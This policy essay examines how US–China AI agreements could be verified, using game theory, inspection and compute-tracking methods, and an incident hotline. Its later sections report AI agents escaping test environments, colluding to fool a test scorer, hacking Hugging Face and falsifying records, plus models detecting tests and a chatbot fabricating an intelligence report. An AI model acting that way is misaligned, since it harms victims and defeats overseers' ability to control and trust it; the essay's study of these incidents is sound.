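The promises that lasted between Washington and Beijing were those where a breach was easy to see and quick to punish. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how far such conditions can replace trust and how good the monitoring has to be. This matters for AI because a state that cheated could gain a great deal and leave little evidence.

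### How likely must detection be?

Suppose two states have made an agreement, and each decides afresh every year whether to keep it. Five numbers describe a state's choice:

- R is what the state gains in a year when both sides comply.
- T is what it gains in a year when it cheats unnoticed.
- P is what it gains in a year without an agreement.
- δ (delta) is the weight of next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now.
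- p is the chance per year that the other side detects the cheating and ends the agreement for good.

Cheating for one year brings in an extra T − R. With probability p, it also costs the state the agreement, so the state gets P instead of R in every later year. That loss is worth δ(R − P) next year, δ²(R − P) the year after, and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

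pδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

If we multiply both sides by 1 − δ, this becomes:

δp(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The condition is the same for a state that plans to keep cheating until someone notices, because it faces the same choice each year. The table shows four cases, all with R = 3 and P = 1.

| T | δ | Gain from cheating for a year | Loss if the agreement ends | Lowest p that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
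| 5 | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | About 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 (certain detection) |
| 11 | 0.9 | 8 | 18 | About 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | None is high enough |

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating can be low. If the yearly chance (p) is 0.11, a state that cheated every year would go undetected for about nine years on average, but it would still gain nothing by cheating because the agreement is worth so much to it. A state that cares only half as much about next year as about this one would be deterred only if it were certain to be caught. If the prize for cheating is also large, as in the last row, even certain detection would not deter it.

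None of the five numbers measures good will, so even a hostile government keeps its promise if the condition holds. If the condition fails, a friendly government still has a reason to break its promise. If T is no larger than R, the state gains nothing by cheating and keeps the promise even when nobody is watching. The American threat of sanctions in 2015 also fits the formula, because it lowered P, the value to China of having no agreement.

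### When a lead looks decisive

Many in Washington see AI as a race with a single winner. That belief raises T, because a state might win by cheating. It also lowers δ, because the winner would no longer need the agreement and the loser might be unable to punish it. Together, these changes move a state from the first row of the table toward the last.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Both could want such warnings if they expected AI development to continue and neither thought a small lead would last. But if a large enough lead gave a permanent advantage, the country in front would have no reason to join. Daley argues that verification would not change this, because it can only protect an interest that both countries already share.

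The belief can do this damage even if it is wrong. Qian argues that Americans who fear China is catching up often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. These mistakes lead them to overestimate what China would gain by cheating, and therefore how closely the United States would have to watch it.

Some evidence suggests that China would gain less from cheating than feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. They save time by distilling American models, adopting methods Americans have already proved, and training on similar data. If American laboratories slowed down under an agreement, a Chinese company that secretly kept going would soon have less to copy. This lowers China's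 gain from cheating (T), though nobody knows exactly how much following is worth. It does not lower T for the United States, whose leading laboratories have nobody ahead of them to follow.

### Gestures that cost something

A state can also try to change what its rival believes. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) modeled how states do this with costly signals, which are gestures that a state with bad intentions would avoid because they give up too much. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

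Suppose a state must give up 5 units of benefit to make a gesture that has an even chance of persuading its rival to cooperate. A sincere state would gain 12 from lasting cooperation, so the gesture is worth 6 to it on average, and it goes ahead. A state that plans to exploit its rival would gain only 8, so the gesture is worth 4 to it, and it holds back. The rival can then treat the gesture as evidence of sincerity. The rival couldn't tell the two kinds of state apart if the gesture required giving up only 3, because both would make it, or if it required giving up 7, because neither would.

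This works only if the sincere state has more to gain than the insincere one. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. If a decisive lead in AI made exploiting the rival worth 20 instead of 8, the insincere state would be more willing to take those risks, and its rival could not tell from any gesture which kind of state it faced. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it, but their subjects faced much lower stakes than national victory or defeat.

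Neither government has made a clear gesture of this kind on AI. China could make one by offering, unasked, to delay publishing model weights by three months, and Washington could make one by offering Chinese software makers early access to a model like Mythos. A government gives up almost nothing by comparison when it makes a speech about human control.

Other states may still learn something from speeches. In *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022), a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public line, because a hostile state would have to conduct its real policy in secret, which is burdensome. By that reasoning, Beijing also learns something when American officials say openly that they mean to stay ahead.

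### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the temptation to cheat but not the harm to a state that complies while its rival cheats. A government may refuse to sign an agreement its rival would probably keep, because even a small chance of a breach is too dangerous.

It also assumes that nobody sees cheating where there is none, but an escaped AI agent can look like a deliberate attack. A government that ended the deal at the first suspicion would soon end one that both sides were keeping, while waiting for proof would lower p.

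A state also contains many actors, who may work against each other. A Chinese company could break a rule that Beijing wanted to keep, and the US Commerce Department can issue a restriction that spoils a negotiation led by the Treasury. Payoffs depend on domestic politics too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A president might therefore gain from a slowdown whatever China did.

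Nobody can measure T, R and P for AI, so the formula cannot predict whether a particular agreement will hold. It can still show which changes make a promise easier to keep.

### Ways to detect a breach

Some verification methods work without the other side's consent, while others depend on its cooperation. Researchers have designed many more methods than anyone uses. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other scholars, considers methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It finds that these vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

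Both countries already use **satellites and spies** to watch each other. A data center with tens of thousands of AI chips needs power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images. Outside researchers have estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But an image cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. Spies might find out, though the country being spied on would not know how often they succeed.

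Only partial **chip counts** are possible. Washington can use Nvidia's sales records, and now the company's location tracking, to count some of the American chips in China. It knows less about smuggled chips and Huawei's chips. Beijing has no similar records of the chips in American data centers. A full count would need a register that tracked every advanced chip from the factory onward, which the two countries don't have.

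**Inspections** of data centers are technically simple. Inspectors could count the chips, measure the power supply and look at the wiring, since training a large model requires fast connections among thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible but that physical inspections can often replace them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that studies catastrophic risks from AI. So a lack of permission may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of technology. No public agreement lets American or Chinese inspectors into each other's AI data centers.

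Records of computation would show what a site's chips had been doing. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days of capacity over 30 days. If its declared jobs account for 240,000 chip-days, inspectors would ask whether the chips were idle for the other 60,000 or may have been training a secret model. To check the declared jobs, inspectors could rerun parts of a few, chosen at random, on computers they trusted and compare the results.

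This is still mostly a design. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, some systems perform the same operation more than once, and a manufacturer could build in a hidden flaw that falsifies the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses these problems in turn. It proposes six layers of verification that combine chips' own security features, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, so that one layer can cover another's weaknesses. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), calls for exercises in which experts try to evade such a system, and for more work on tamper-proof hardware.

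**An exchange of test results** would be easy to arrange, but the results would be hard to check. Anyone can repeat a test on an open-weight model, but for a closed model, a government could report the score of a weaker version. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which makes even an honestly reported score less reliable. A digital fingerprint of the weights could prove that the released model is the one that was tested, but someone would have to compare the fingerprints on the developer's own machines.

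**Whistleblowers** can reveal breaches that machines miss. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected from Iraq after a family quarrel and exposed weapons programs that inspectors had not found. Large AI projects need many skilled people, any of whom might talk. But no government can count on a defection. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence, and an American who revealed a classified project to foreigners would also risk prison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to protect such people from their own governments, but neither government has agreed to any such protection.

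Several weak methods can together have a much better chance of detecting a breach than any one alone. Suppose satellites have a 5 percent chance per year of revealing a breach, chip records 10 percent and whistleblowers 5 percent. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, so p is about 0.19. That is enough for the first case in the table above but far too low for T = 11. However, the methods may not be independent, since a secret data center small enough for satellites to miss would probably also have fewer employees who could report it.

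### Checks that reveal too much

States often refuse better monitoring, even though it would seem to solve the problem. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains these refusals with a condition close to the one above. In its model, a state that arms in secret pays a cost and succeeds only with some probability each period. The faster it could succeed and the more power it would gain, the better the monitoring must be.

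Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, two rivals could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. (The last row of the table has no solution because its payoffs are fixed, whereas Coe and Vaynman let the two sides bargain over the reward for compliance.) But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to allow enough access to show compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by using what it learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

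Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because inspectors might have exposed its weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only capital ships (the largest warships), which foreign spies could count. For similar reasons, most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

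AI data centers fall in between. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on making bombs from it, which is quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Counting chips is more like checking the plants, and finding out what the chips compute is more like looking for the bomb work. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve researchers, customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

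Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous for closed states whose governments or armed forces run the inspected sites. That describes China better than the United States, where private companies own the leading laboratories and journalists report on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic now hold details of unpublished weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet, so American officials also have much to fear from a Chinese inspector in those companies' data centers.

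New technology can help by collecting less information. A chip could report only whether a run had stayed below the limit, backed by a mathematical proof, without revealing the run itself. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that inspectors should receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what they took. Whether this would work against a determined government is still conjecture. Vaynman points out in an earlier article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. A government that hands over harmless-looking records today must also consider what a better AI system could infer from them in five years.

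Daley describes how this can become a cycle. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's skeptics then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of espionage.

In the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that seven inspections would be enough and three too few. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

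### Training runs that get harder to see

Most proposals for limiting AI development rely on measuring computing power, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. They might require a state to declare any training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Such a rule works only if the most capable models need runs of that size.

Anthropic cast doubt on this in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, not only from more computing power, and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure in a California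 law but has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the company does not seem to be acting out of self-interest.

Larger training runs are easier to find. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might average 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, which takes a sizable industrial site. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which would fit in part of an ordinary data center. The 60,000 missing chip-days in the earlier example would allow about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

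A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but inspectors would have to look inside many more buildings, most of them used for permitted work. Any threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run just under the threshold would produce a model that once needed nine times as much computing power.

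AI progress may now be outpacing the growth in computing power. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the speedup came mainly from the company's use of AI in its own research. METR cautioned that the speedup might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

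An agreement could limit a measurement of the model instead of the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's figures show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR). A limit based on loss would at least reflect that acceleration, whatever caused it.

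But Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall capability, while its o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate loss once it became a target.

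He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and audits by outsiders working inside the companies. These would describe the danger more accurately than a count of operations, but a rival would find them much harder to check from a distance. A foreign government can photograph a power station, but nearly all of these measures require access to the models.

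Limits on computing power still have some value. McCandlish regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research, and the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the disclosure bad news for agreements checked through computing power, but one reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Laboratories also need many chips for experiments and for running the AI agents that help with research. An agreement could therefore limit the total number of chips a company controls, which is easier to count than the operations in one run. But the company could still build something dangerous with the chips it was allowed to keep.

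The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Daley notes that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. In the formula, late detection has the same effect as a low δ, because the penalty comes after the cheating state has already benefited.

### Why "a human decides" is hard to check

Washington and Beijing have shown more interest in human control of weapons than in limits on training. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would work. Any explanation would have to deal with the fact that human control leaves almost no outward trace.

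A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program chose its target. Inspectors could visit a command post and watch an officer approve each strike, but a technician could switch off the approval step after they left and turn it on again before the next visit. The system's log might record that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer understood the decision or had time to refuse. A government could also falsify the log.

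Reaction time is one clue to whether a person approved an action. If a swarm of drones changes targets within a tenth of a second, no person approved the change. But a state can add a 30-second delay to make it look as if a person did, and many military operations take hours to prepare, so their timing wouldn't show whether a person approved them.

To check properly, inspectors would need to examine the software during real operations. The software contains some of a country's most sensitive secrets, including how it finds targets and how quickly it can strike, so the conflict between transparency and security is about as severe as it can be. The two armed forces could describe their procedures to each other or demonstrate them in exercises. That might clear up misunderstandings, but a demonstration shows only what a system can do with a person involved.

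If a breach is very unlikely to be detected, a state will keep its promise only if cheating brings no advantage. Cheating probably brings none with nuclear weapons, but it is more likely to with drones and missile defense, where a few seconds can decide who survives.

Warnings of AI incidents are sometimes easier to check. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese engineers might find it and notice that no warning had come. They still could not tell whether Washington had hidden the incident or had never heard of it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. A reporting law would let Washington warn China of incidents it might otherwise not hear about, and would make a missing warning stronger evidence that Washington had hidden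 one.

The table applies the same reasoning to norms that the two governments have discussed or outsiders have proposed. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence so far. A state that believed a decisive lead was possible would expect to gain more from cheating on any norm that affects development.

| Norm | Gain from cheating | Visibility of a breach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Very small | Almost none | Likely to hold out of self-interest |
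| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Speed in battle, which may be decisive | Almost none, unless a weapon reacts too fast for a person | Cannot be checked; weakest in wartime |
| Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | Avoids embarrassment and protects secrets | Fair if the incident crosses the border; poor otherwise | Could hold for cross-border incidents |
| Do not attack hospitals | Small for a government | Damage is obvious, the attacker less so | Could hold between governments, but does not stop criminals |
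| Stay out of power grids and nuclear command systems | Large in a crisis | Poor until something breaks | Weak |
| Share testing methods | Learning more than one reveals | Each side sees what it receives but not what the other withholds | Easy to start in small, equal steps |
| Test models before release | Weeks or months saved | Test results are checkable for open-weight models, poor for closed ones | Partly checkable |
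| Delay publishing the weights of dangerous models | Customers and publicity | High for the release date; lower for when the model was ready | The easiest limit to check, once both sides agree on a threshold |
| Declare large training runs | Surprise, and possibly a lasting lead | Fair for the largest runs; falling as algorithms improve | Needs inspections that neither side has accepted |
| Cap the hacking ability of closed or secret models | Very large for spy agencies | Almost none | Cannot be checked at present |

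## Would a channel for AI incidents work in a crisis?

A government willing to warn its rival of an AI accident must first know that the accident happened. In the best-documented case so far, a company took about a week to realize that its AI agents had carried out a break-in.

### From accident to answer

Before one government can warn the other, someone must notice the incident, judge it serious enough to report and get permission to disclose it. The message then has to reach the other capital. Officials there must check that it is genuine, decide whether they believe it and answer. The September texts created the channel but don't describe any of these steps. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes.

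| Step | What officials have said publicly | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the incident | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their government |
| Judge it | It should be "serious" or threaten national security (Bessent) | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| Clear it for disclosure | Nothing | Who may release facts about an unreleased model or a military system |
| Send the warning | It should go swiftly (Bessent) | The deadline, the agency in charge and its staff |
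| Authenticate it | Nothing | How the recipient can tell a real message from a fake |
| Believe it | The aim is "more transparency" (Bessent) | What evidence the sender must supply |
| Answer it | Nothing | Whether the recipient must reply, or wait before retaliating |

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no enforcement or verification. Vague wording helped the two governments agree on it, but in an emergency officials would have to settle the details left open while also dealing with the incident.

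Experts disagree about which incidents would warrant using the channel. Paul Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh from the think tank IAPS, would count only events that endanger life or property and need "an urgent large-scale response". The break-in at Hugging Face, which people often cite as a reason for having a channel, would meet Triolo's test but probably not the other two.

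It is also unclear whether one government could decide alone that an incident was serious. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, that Beijing insists on equal standing because it does not want Washington to control the definition.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to stay in isolated test environments. It let outside researchers investigate what the agents did, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer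 worked so that they could fool it. They tried to alter records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13, and the researchers did not assess the company's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. But OpenAI agents had hijacked accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for flaws as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, found that the company had missed several warning signs.

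The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by AI agents and had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI, too, did not know that its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times). Staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18–19, the two companies first discussed the break-in around July 20, and OpenAI went public on July 21. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

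### If the target had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models, instead of Hugging Face. Alibaba's engineers might have noticed as quickly as Hugging Face did and seen that AI agents were involved. They would have reported this to the Chinese authorities, who might have told them to keep quiet. The FBI learned of the real break-in from Hugging Face, so it would have heard nothing about this one.

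OpenAI would then have lacked the public announcement that came just before its own discovery. Its break-in at an Australian government health data portal suggests how long discovery might have taken without one. That break-in happened on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, according to ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. At that pace, Washington would not have learned of a July break-in at ModelScope until September, if at all.

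Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would have had records of thousands of actions but no explanation for them. The NSA would have been an obvious suspect, because the Ministry of State Security had accused it of hacking China's time service nine months earlier. If Beijing had publicly accused the NSA again, American officials could have honestly denied it, but a false denial would have sounded the same.

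Once Washington knew, it would probably have told Beijing if OpenAI was about to disclose the break-in, because Beijing would have read the news anyway. Washington would have been more likely to stay silent if OpenAI had found the break-in in old logs and nobody in China had complained. Telling Beijing would then have meant volunteering an embarrassing story about an unreleased model to the United States' main rival, with no written duty to do so.

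In either case, the most useful first message would have been one from Beijing asking Washington whether the agents were American. OpenAI found the evidence within three days of Hugging Face's announcement. If Beijing had asked on July 13 and Washington had passed the question to every large American laboratory, an answer might have come by July 16. But officials have described the channel as a way to send warnings, and have not said whether either government must answer a question or ask its companies to search their logs.

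Even a warning between allies can be slow to reach the right people. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. It sent the email 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with the message. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. A Chinese agency that received such an email from an American company would have even more reason to suspect a hoax.

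### If the agents had been Chinese

Suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory got into an American hospital network. The laboratory might be as slow to notice as OpenAI was. Chinese models have got out of test environments too. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that an American security company found Kimi K3 had got out of a British government test environment.

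China has stronger rules for reporting incidents to the government. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Elmgren and Koh write that a national emergency plan issued that year lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But rules written mainly to protect Chinese networks may not cover damage abroad, and a laboratory that expected the US to blacklist it would have good reason to interpret them narrowly. Officials in Beijing would also need their superiors' approval before admitting anything to Washington.

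Open weights also make it harder to tell who is responsible for an incident. OpenAI could search its own logs because it was running the agents. But anyone can run Kimi K3, so agents built on it might belong to a Beijing laboratory, a criminal gang in Europe or an American student. If American officials asked whether China was responsible, Chinese officials might not know. If they said so, American officials who suspected a deliberate attack would probably think they were being evasive.

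Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a government's own models does not settle which government should report an incident when a model made in one country runs in another. Having the country where the agents were running report it would be more practical, since that government can seize the computers. The country where the model was made could still help by explaining how it behaves.

### Reasons to stay silent

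A government has the most reason to warn when the victim is likely to find the intrusion and trace it anyway. An early explanation may prevent retaliation, and the victim can repair the damage sooner. The government that gives the warning can also expect a warning in return when its own hospitals are at risk.

A useful warning about an AI incident would give away secrets. It would describe what the AI agents did, which would reveal what an unreleased model can do. It might also identify a software flaw that the recipient's spies could use against others before anyone fixed it. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

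Companies have their own reasons not to disclose incidents. The Hugging Face breach would probably raise questions about liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and a company's lawyers will resist any statement that a victim could use in court. Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting is still voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report some critical safety incidents to a state office, but the law normally allows them 15 days, which is much too long in a crisis.

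A government is most tempted to stay silent about an AI incident when the other side has not noticed it. In September, CNN reported that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to Wang's account of the CNN story, aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know about the matter.

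Wang connects this near miss to the AI channel, which Bessent proposed two days after the story appeared. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the two governments had been planning AI talks since May. But the case shows that a channel might miss even a mistake that could have led to shooting between the two countries' forces. No AI agent had escaped and nobody had been hurt, so American officials could easily have decided there was nothing to report. They would also have been reluctant to tell Beijing how they watch Chinese ships.

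### False alibis

A government could also use the channel to lie. It might attack a power company on purpose, then tell the other side that an AI agent had escaped during a test. Chinese leaders already see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report. American officials believe that Chinese hackers have spent years preparing to sabotage American utilities, so they would be just as suspicious of a Chinese message about an accident.

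In a hypothetical set of ten break-ins, two are accidents and eight are deliberate. Both accidents produce honest warnings. If the attackers falsely claim an accident in half of the deliberate cases, the victim receives six messages, four of them false. If the sender has to supply evidence that only one of the eight attackers can fake, the victim receives three messages, one of them false. A real victim would not know these proportions, but requiring evidence would still make each message more believable.

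Anyone who gives a false alibi also has to admit where the attack came from. Spy agencies usually want to hide that, so the lie is most useful when the victim is about to find out anyway. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is therefore more credible than one that follows an accusation.

Even a government that was telling the truth would struggle to provide good evidence. More than 7 percent of the agent transcripts in METR's data contained deliberately falsified output, though the investigators did not see the agents succeed in altering the original records. The Record noted that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's first accounts disagreed about how the agents had got in. Hugging Face's chief executive still accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, but a Chinese security ministry that received two conflicting accounts would have been much less likely to do so.

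The channel could make some crises worse. Silence after a break-in proves little today, but once both governments have promised to warn each other, officials may treat it as a sign of guilt even when it is innocent, as OpenAI's silence until at least July 18 would have been. The governments would need to agree that a missing warning proves nothing in the first days after a break-in.

### What earlier channels achieved

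The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963 because they had to wait for messages to be decoded and translated during the Cuban missile crisis, as RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* recounts. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated. Operators tested it every hour. They coded messages using tapes of random characters, which each government supplied and which were used only once. This method let each side keep its own codes secret, and no amount of computing power can break it if the tapes stay secret. An AI channel could use the same method, which would protect it from the kinds of weaknesses that AI has recently found in other cryptography.

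The US–Soviet hotline helped in a situation much like the one the AI channel is meant for. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft to see whether they did what Johnson had said. A Chinese engineer who finds an American AI agent in a network has no similarly simple way to check its purpose.

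The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked at a lower level, between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. The agreement banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, and gave captains signals for announcing their maneuvers. The navies also met regularly to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement did not prevent deliberate acts, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

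The closest precedent for a duty to report accidents is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and endanger people there, and to keep a contact point open at all times. The United States and China both belong. But reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional, and spy agencies would probably want a similar exception for their AI models.

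Even this binding treaty has failed to produce a warning. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Other countries could still detect the release because fallout drifts across borders, but an AI agent inside a foreign network might go unnoticed.

American and Chinese leaders and generals also have hotlines, but these have often failed when needed. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Under the two militaries' 2008 agreement, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. A former Pentagon adviser told the Associated Press that when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance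 ship in 2009, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials spoke about 24 hours later.

The best-known refusal came on February 4, 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's Defense Ministry said that by shooting down the balloon, the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the Associated Press that the equipment was not the problem. China's political system relies on slow consultation among leaders and leaves little room for generals to settle matters by telephone.

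The balloon also shows that an explanation can come in time and still fail to convince. Before the shootdown, China said the balloon was doing weather research and had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon and have not changed their minds, but President Biden later said it had been blown off course. A government reporting an escaped AI agent could likewise fail to convince the other if it told the truth about the accident but lied about what the agent was for.

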